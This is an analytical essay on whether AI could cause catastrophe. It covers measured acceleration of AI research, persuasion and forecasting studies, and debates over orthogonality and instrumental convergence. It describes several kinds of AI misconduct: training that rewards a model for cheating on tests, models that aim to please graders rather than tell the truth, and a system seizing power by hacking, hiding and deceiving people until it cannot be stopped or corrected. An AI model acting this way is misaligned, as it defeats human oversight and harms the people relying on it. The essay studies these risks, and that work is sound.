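Thorstad's argument from linear gains depends partly on the choice of scale. Ord points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess and Go, are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of winning of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 to about 100 to 1, so a player who gains points steadily improves their odds exponentially. Thorstad could fairly answer that anyone who prefers the odds still has to explain why they matter for designing better AI. A forecast of vertical growth avoids this problem, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its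 logarithm.

Another reader of the digest asked why growth has to be "sustained" if a few days of explosion might be enough to end human control. The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. Sustained growth is a reasonable requirement for defining the singularity, but the concern about control doesn't depend on it. The first reader noted that AI could supply far more intellectual labour than all of humanity even if no single system were orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

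Thorstad grants that some arguments for catastrophe don't depend on an intelligence explosion, but says they have more to prove, because slower improvement would give people longer to react and rivals longer to stop any one system from becoming dominant. He says his reasons place a burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, and does not claim that one is physically impossible. There was little direct evidence in 2024 on how much AI was speeding up its own development, but there is more now.

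### Measurements inside Anthropic

The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks on the assessment. Its staff had access to Anthropic's internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

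Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) traces the estimate to an index that Anthropic compiles from its models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all its evidence, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

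The result depends on how METR analyses the tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

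These conclusions are hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that this figure applies only to well-specified tasks. The omission can mislead readers, because work without a clear right answer, such as choosing which research direction to pursue, may not have sped up as much.

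Anthropic had described its progress more cautiously. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold gives little warning if a company can't be sure whether its models have crossed it.

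If AI did a share s of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1 / (1 − s) times as fast. For research to go 1.8 times as fast, AI would have to do about 44 percent of the work, or less if it also helped people with their part. By the same formula, research could go at most 10 times as fast if AI did 90 percent of the work and 100 times as fast if it did 99 percent, so automating the last few percent could speed up research more than automating everything before it.

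*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data on the automation of its research. Todd projects that Claude will lead that research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest for AI, so automation could slow.

METR's finding about computing power also affects how far the process could go. If models are improving faster without a matching rise in the computing power used to train them, a software-driven explosion becomes more plausible, since AI researchers can improve algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. But the constant k in the growth model rises with the computing power available for research, so computing power could become the bottleneck Thorstad expects if researchers need ever more of it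 for experiments.

### From a doubling to an explosion

In an explosion, each doubling of capability would take less time than the one before. If a model's capability used to double every year and now doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year instead of twofold, but growth is still exponential unless the doubling time keeps shrinking. One change of pace is not enough to tell whether it will. The change could be the start of the period in Ord's sequence when the growth rate climbs, or a one-time gain from AI taking over the easier parts of the work. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too, since METR's estimate covers one company over about a year.

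More data of the same kind would help but might not settle the question. Ord shows that whether growth becomes vertical depends on the whole future course of the curve, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule it out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the measurements are also becoming more difficult. One popular measure is METR's "time horizon", which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. Ord points out that a model's time horizon would become infinite if it never failed at the kind of task tested, even if it still lacked creativity or learned slowly.

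The evidence is still enough to revise one sceptical claim. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that sixty years after Good's paper there was no empirical support for an intelligence explosion. He said that self-improvement experiments had levelled off after one or two rounds, that people had devised every major new design, and that the record showed no sign of acceleration. He also argued that progress was becoming more expensive. Annual spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

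Some of this evidence was weak even in 2025. MMLU has a maximum score of 100 percent, so gains must shrink as models approach it. El Louadi calculated his smooth curve of progress from the growth in computing power, not directly from test results, and his formula assumes a smooth relationship between computing power and progress. The curve therefore could not have shown an acceleration caused by better algorithms, however large.

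METR's findings now contradict the claim that progress is not accelerating. They also weaken the claim that progress comes only from companies using more computing power, since faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. AI is measurably speeding up AI research, which is the first thing an intelligence explosion would require. El Louadi is still right that nobody has observed the rest, a loop in which each system builds a better successor, faster than the last, without people directing the work.

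The difference between fast and explosive growth may not matter much for control. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate, along with many of the same dangers. The most important question for the next few years is whether the pace keeps rising, which depends on bottlenecks and generation times. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

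## Whether greater intelligence brings power

The third step of the argument is that a system much better than people at cognitive tasks could gain the ability to change the world. People who defend this step often compare humans with gorillas, as Bostrom did in *Superintelligence* and Russell did in *Human Compatible*, where he named it the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. Although few people wish gorillas harm, people clear forest for farms and mines, and the gorillas can neither stop them nor understand what they are doing. If machines came to exceed people in intelligence as people exceed gorillas, human survival might depend on the machines in the same way.

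### What human power rests on

Intelligence only partly explains human dominance. An unarmed person alone in a forest is no match for a gorilla, and people with brains much like ours lived for a very long time without endangering gorillas as a species. Today there are about eight billion people and a few hundred thousand gorillas. People have guns, chainsaws and a store of knowledge that no individual could rebuild. They also have companies, armies and governments, through which millions of strangers can work together.

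Clever people can be helpless without inherited knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they did not know how to prepare the local food safely.

AI systems would get some of these advantages easily. Developers can run as many copies of a model as their chips allow, and training on human writing gives it much of what people have learned. Tools and institutional access are harder for it to get. A model has no hands, and the law generally does not let it own property or sign contracts in its own name. But people may give it much of what it lacks, because an agent is more useful with a bank account and passwords, and it can act through a person or company with legal standing.

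The comparison with gorillas also leaves out two important differences. People build AI systems, choose what the systems learn and control their electricity supply, whereas gorillas had no such control over people. On the other hand, machines would start in a world that already has farming, writing and factories, which people had to invent. The comparison therefore shows that a more intelligent species can come to dominate a stronger one, but not that machines would dominate people, or how long that would take.

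### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from human history in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that the important property is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. Technology has enabled people to alter the climate, although their brains barely differ from those of ancestors who could not. They regard AI as more technology for people to use, so they compare it with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

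Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. They think capability can lead to power, and power to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they try to make the systems' goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful. Their methods come largely from ordinary engineering: giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, making its actions reversible, and building in circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong.

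Whether greater intelligence brings AI power depends largely on whether people using AI can stay ahead of AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people cannot do this in chess, where a person paired with a program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. They think few real tasks are like chess, because few depend on superhuman speed. But it matters which tasks are like chess, as well as how many. If finding flaws in software becomes one of them, people will still have AI to defend them but will add little to the defence themselves, so their safety will depend on whether they can trust that AI.

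The essay's other main claim is that technology changes society slowly. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate stages, and each takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital program for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases in real use. It had done well in its developer's tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

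A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Another reply, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved on to work that needed brains, and asks what they will do if machines replace brain power too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. This answer holds only as long as people supervise well enough to be worth their wages.

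The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but not the one about safety, citing the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that the two arguments are separate. Slow adoption limits the effect on jobs, but attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work. Kapoor and Narayanan think protection against misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much society invests in its defences.

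This clarification weakens the essay as a reply to fears about superintelligence. An AI system that tried to take power would resemble the attacker, not a hospital that needs years to approve new software. The essay also leaves out military AI, where governments might accept risks that a regulator would not allow a company to take.

### Can AI out-persuade people?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at many tasks. They therefore expect AI not to do much better than trained people at forecasting world events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They specify self-interest because participants in most tests of AI persuasion have little or nothing to lose. In one test they criticise, participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity, and people often give to charity anyway.

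The largest comparison with skilled persuaders comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically spent about 14 minutes chatting with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI models beat every group of people:

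| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

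The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

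In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

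These participants had agreed to talk with someone who would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

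Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero. The hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics, 40 percent of the group never saw basic income mentioned. But if the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, their opinions still moved by only about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.6), so passing remarks evidently persuade much less than a sustained argument.

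Neither experiment tests persuasion against self-interest. People lose nothing by changing a survey answer, and those who give a few pence to charity may be doing just what they want. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to support basic income might even gain from the policy. A direct test would have to try to get people to hand over their savings or their employer's passwords, and an ethics board is unlikely to approve that. The AI did beat world champions in text, which is evidence against the broader idea that skilled people are already near the limit of persuasion, but the results don't show whether it would keep that lead when the listener has a lot to lose.

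A system seeking human help might not need to be exceptionally persuasive. If it contacted a million people and one in a thousand agreed, it would have 1,000 helpers. But any of the 999,000 people who refused might report it, so this approach would be hard to keep secret.

### Can AI out-forecast people?

The newest comparison with expert forecasters dates from 1 December 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The score depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is:

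score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

If the professionals gave 80 percent to something that happened and the AI team gave 65.5 percent, the AI team scores −20. The average results were:

| Tournament | AI team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
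| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −0.26 is like giving 79.8 percent where the professionals gave 80, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and AI systems, for the first time in the summer of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

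ForecastBench, another test, supports the same conclusion. Its operator announced in July that several AI systems had probably matched "superforecasters", people with outstanding prediction records (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It adds that some AI systems may simply copy the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objections are reasonable. They apply less to the Metaculus tournaments, which use new forecasts from a human team. In the spring tournament, Metaculus also hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems.

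Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore held so far, since AI would have to greatly outperform experts to refute it. But the gap has almost closed since they made the prediction, and the next year or two should show whether AI stops near the human level. Alexander gives a 70 percent chance that it will go far beyond that level. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he still expects the practical gains to be modest. He guesses that if skilled bettors give a 50 percent chance to an event that is going to happen, the best possible AI might assign it 54 to 62 percent.

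If the limit is that close, forecasting is a poor test of whether AI can become powerful. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become wildly superhuman at most things but not at forecasting. It compares this to saying that AI won't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game decided by luck. A machine that forecast elections no better than an expert could still be far better than people at designing weapons or breaking into computers.

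Planning also requires a system to forecast what would happen if it took a particular action, not just what is likely to happen anyway. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "what if" questions in tests about a year earlier, and that experts he spoke to still thought them worse than top superforecasters.

An AI that is only as accurate as human forecasters can still have an advantage if it is faster and cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes an AI service that answered a question for him in five minutes for $8, where a human team might take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. The founder of one AI forecasting company told him that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If accurate, this is a small example of capability turning into power. But it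 also shows a limit, because the founder did not expect to repeat the gain. The system had already made the easiest profits, and competitors with similar AI were pursuing the rest.

### From ideas to effects

Outside software and finance, someone usually has to test a good idea, build it, get permission to use it and persuade people to accept it before it changes anything, and these steps are slower than having the idea. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to show that each version was safe on real roads before attempting more with the next. They add that organisations rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, and that societies will not allow unlimited experiments on people.

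If AI speeds up only the early stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test eight. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still tests eight, and its backlog grows by twelve a month instead of two. The laboratory benefits only if AI also helps it choose better ideas or test them faster.

A new chip plant takes years to build and depends on suppliers around the world. A government can also block a plan by refusing a licence, freezing a bank account or shutting down a data centre. Many plans fail because workers, customers or voters won't go along with them.

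These obstacles would slow an AI system that worked openly. They offer less protection against one that worked mainly through computers, because copying a program, moving money or breaking into a network requires no factory or permit. Some also depend on people wanting to keep them. A government that fears falling behind a rival may speed up its approvals, and a company may give its agents more access because its competitors have done so.

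### Taking power

In the most familiar scenario, an AI system seizes power. The system, or many copies of it, might break into computers where nobody can switch it off, steal money or earn it by trading, and get people to do physical work by paying or deceiving them. It would have to hide all this until it was too strong to stop. Whether it could succeed depends on the obstacles above and on the defenders, who would have AI systems of their own. The defenders could notice something wrong at each stage, so a seizure probably requires either a large lead in capability or inattentive defenders.

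People could also seize power with the help of AI, before AI systems gained any themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI might concentrate influence among those who can afford the best systems. If everyone has access, influence might go to the companies that build the systems, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

### Handing over power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose power gradually. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and people create and spread culture. This gives people influence, since workers can strike and citizens can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of the work, these institutions can carry on without most people, who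 then lose much of that influence.

Each step towards this could be sensible. A bank might let AI decide on small loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, then on larger loans, and later close the department that checked them. A ministry might let AI draft regulations that no official has time to read in full. Anyone who holds back has higher costs or slower decisions, so competition pushes them to do the same. The changes can also reinforce each other. If a government gets most of its income from taxing AI companies instead of wages, it has more reason to listen to those companies, which can use their influence to remove whatever still slows them down.

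Machines could gain control by this route without an intelligence explosion or a single machine that exceeds people at everything. Thousands of different systems could share the work, and each would only have to be cheaper or better than people at its own job. None of them needs to want power, plan ahead or coordinate with the others, because people make the decisions that hand over control. Uneven ability offers little protection, since people will use each system where it is strong.

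Narayanan and Kapoor describe part of the same process. They write that if a person has to approve every action an AI takes, the person tends to approve actions without checking them, or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. They expect markets to correct the worst failures, because poorly controlled AI will make too many costly errors. That is a good reason to expect companies to prevent errors that cost them money, but a weaker reason to expect people in general to keep their influence. A lending system can be accurate and profitable for the bank while leaving its customers with nobody who can explain or reverse a decision.

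People can rely on something without losing control of it. Passengers depend on pilots and patients on surgeons, but they can choose another airline or hospital, and independent experts can investigate when something goes wrong. Reliance becomes dangerous when nobody outside the system can still judge its work, or when going back would be too difficult. If the process is slow, people have time to notice this, and voters would keep the legal right to reverse it. But they would have to agree on what was wrong without any single event forcing them to act, and much of their information and advice might come from AI.

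People also don't always defer to machines that predict better than they do. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree to a treaty to slow down AI, a cause his movement supports. Their forecasts were 1 percent and 2.2 percent. He decided the question was probably outside their strengths, and admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it really challenged his worldview.

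## Why a more capable system might have harmful goals and resist correction

A machine that could out-plan every government would pose little danger if it did what people wanted and let them correct its mistakes. The fourth and fifth steps of the argument are that such a machine may pursue goals that conflict with ours, and that people may then be unable to correct it. The case for both steps begins with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. These are claims about agents in general, but the likelihood of a conflict depends on how developers train real systems.

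### Two claims about goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent it is. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) points out that chess programs can differ in strength while sharing the same goal. The goal can also change while the strength stays the same. A chess program searches through possible moves and plays the one with the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the program will search just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

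*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two claims that people use the thesis to make. The first is that almost any motivation can be combined with high intelligence. The second is that a highly intelligent system is about equally likely to have any set of motivations. The chess example supports only the first claim, which means that nobody can count on a machine becoming kind as it becomes more intelligent, but not that a harmful goal is likely.

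Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with different goals would share some of the same means. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of a superintelligence that only wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. If it calculates a trillion digits a day and its operators switch it off after ten days, it will reach 10 trillion digits. Running for a year would get it to 365 trillion, and running for a year with twice as many chips would get it to 730 trillion. Its goal doesn't include survival or more chips, but both lead to more digits, and they would be just as useful to a machine that counted grains of sand. Bostrom's list of such means also includes self-improvement, better technology and keeping the goal itself unchanged. People could get in the machine's way because they might switch it off and they use resources it could use.

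### Whether machines would want to dominate

Steven Pinker thinks that people who expect machines to seize power are mistaking a human trait for a feature of intelligence in general. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and gathering resources because it evolved through natural selection, a competitive process. A designed system need not have these goals. It could be like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He made the same point in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he described despots and serial killers as products of evolution in "a certain species of primate".

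Pinker is right that intelligence does not bring a will to dominate, a point close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But if goals are separate from intelligence, they could be harmful as easily as harmless. The machine that calculates pi would compete with people for chips without wanting to dominate anyone. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins by quoting a similar story from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. The story may be far-fetched, but its superintelligent AI needs no drive to dominate. It exterminates humanity because people have become "too much of an impediment" to its spreading factories and solar panels.

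In his September letter to Alexander, Pinker called most such scenarios "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns people's bodies into paperclips. He argues in Popular Science that these scenarios depend on engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. The machine must also be able to rewire brains yet misunderstand simple instructions, so that it floods a town when someone asks it to maintain the water level behind a dam. In his view, working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

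This is a fair criticism of stories about literal-minded machines, and today's language models usually understand what a request means. But a system can understand an intention without acting on it, as Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something implies. A salesperson on commission may know that the company wants satisfied customers and still sell them insurance they don't need.

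His contrast between evolved and designed systems also doesn't fit modern AI well. A model's goals come from training, which resembles evolution because it strengthens whatever has done well. But developers decide what counts as doing well, and they don't have to reward a model for beating its rivals.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They argue that these two premises do not together show a risk to human existence, because each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The premise about control refers to general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the premise about goals refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

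Müller and Cannon think the argument would still fail if it used one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A program with purely instrumental intelligence may beat everyone at chess but have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would need a wider view, realising, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. But a system able to do that should also be able to consider whether winning matters so much, as people do when they let a child win or abandon a game to deal with something more important. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that can work out that robbing a bank would help it to win by bribery, and they see no reason why it would never consider that some things are more important than winning at Go.

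Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but he thinks it would rarely change that goal. Suppose a machine built to make paperclips considers whether protecting ecosystems is more important. It would compare the two goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. Switching would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal.

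Häggström allows for unusual cases in which a machine would give up its goal. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximizer adopts the other machine's goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then give up its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

This is a good reply if the machine judges everything by one fixed goal, but real systems may not work that way. Häggström says it is debatable whether people have final goals at all, and models trained on human writing may resemble people in this. He also leaves some questions open in case moral truths exist independently of anyone's goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the underlying principle, arguing that an agent can be fully rational in pursuing its goals without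 being required to preserve them.

A machine that did revise its goals might still be unsafe. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligence might accept them, though they add that this might not involve harming anyone. They also say that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people design or use it badly. They acknowledge that they may be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

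### How strong convergence is

Gallow tests instrumental convergence with decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then works out which choices those desires would probably favour.

Gallow points out that something can be worth having but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has no reason to hoard resources or improve her own mind first, since that would only delay the milk.

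Gallow does find three tendencies that hold even when the desires are random:

- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose Sia can choose one of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, and she values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two numbers, and averages are seldom very high. It will be her best option about 29 percent of the time, instead of the 33 percent that an even split would give.
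- **Keeping her desires.** Here Gallow agrees with Bostrom.
- **Keeping more choices for later.** Suppose one path leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the path with more choices 75 percent of the time.

He finds no such general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources. Keeping choices open may sometimes require resources, but it can also just mean not committing too early. He concludes that the three tendencies "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that building a superintelligence would likely lead to catastrophe. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the argument still needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Someone with no money can buy milk if they are given some, but it is less clear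 that more money promotes that goal for someone who already has enough.

A defender can reply that real systems will not have random goals, because companies and governments want agents for large, open-ended tasks such as increasing profits, curing diseases or winning wars. More money, computing power and time nearly always help with these tasks. So convergence may hold for the goals people are likely to give machines, even if it does not follow from rationality alone. Some defenders add that a superintelligence could acquire resources with very little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so nobody can say what would count as one for Sia without assuming something about her desires.

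Competition for resources doesn't have to end in destruction. Countries with conflicting goals usually trade and negotiate, partly because war harms both sides. This is less reassuring if one side is so much stronger that it would lose little in a conflict, and it needs nothing from the other. Gallow thinks we cannot settle the question of danger "from the armchair" and calls for more careful empirical work.

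### How training can produce the wrong goals

Training rewards whatever scores well, which is not always what the developers wanted. Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs and rewards it whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. The model can write a program that works, or it can cheat by writing one that passes the tests without doing the job. Assume that honest attempts pass 30 percent of the time and cheating attempts 90 percent of the time. Assume also that, after each round, the model cheats as often as the rewarded attempts did:

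| Round | Attempts that cheat | Rewarded attempts that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 90% |

The developer never wanted a model that cheats, and at first the model seldom cheated. Real training is more complicated, but it also makes cheating more common whenever cheating earns more reward than honest work. Better checking can reverse this. If the developer catches four out of five of the cheats that would have passed, the success rate of cheating falls from 90 percent to 18 percent, and each round of training makes cheating rarer. But the developer must be able to recognise cheating, which is harder when a model's work is too long or too advanced for anyone to follow.

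Even an accurate score may not show what goal a model has learned. A model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to please its graders will give the same answers to every question the graders can check, so they earn the same rewards. They may differ only later, on questions where the graders don't know the truth.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers it very likely that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that AI systems with motivations quite unlike ours can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". Such a system would be safe if it did as people asked in every situation where doing otherwise could cause a disaster. This is a lower standard than giving a machine perfectly human values, but it is still hard to verify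 because developers cannot safely create every such situation in a test.

### From today's systems to more capable ones

A model that cheats or deceives in tests is strong evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that a much more capable system would pursue a harmful goal for years and defend it against correction. The model may have learned a habit that scored well in training without having any lasting aim.

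A more capable model should misunderstand fewer instructions, but it should also find more ways to score well without doing the task. If training methods stay much the same, failures in today's systems are therefore a reason to expect some misalignment in later ones, but they do not show how severe it would be.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Some papers assumed that machines would become conscious, and one expected AI to develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. The argument from training does not depend on these assumptions. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, so their review does not cover later work.

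### Why correction could fail

Engineers make most technologies safer by learning from failures. They have to notice a failure, understand it, think of a repair and carry it out. A superintelligence would surpass them in the abilities these steps require. It would also have a reason to prevent any repair that would interfere with its goal.

People already face threats that adapt to countermeasures, such as criminals who adjust to police methods and bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. People can usually study what has changed and respond, because criminals are no more intelligent than the police and bacteria cannot plan. A superintelligence could stay ahead of people at each step. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) therefore says that if such a system threatens human existence, humanity "likely gets only one chance" to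 respond correctly.

This difference applies only to systems that surpass people at the abilities needed for correction. Developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but the lessons may not carry over to more capable ones. A cashier's honesty with small change is limited evidence of how they would act with the keys to the vault. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models of the time were becoming harder to oversee.

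### Human frailty

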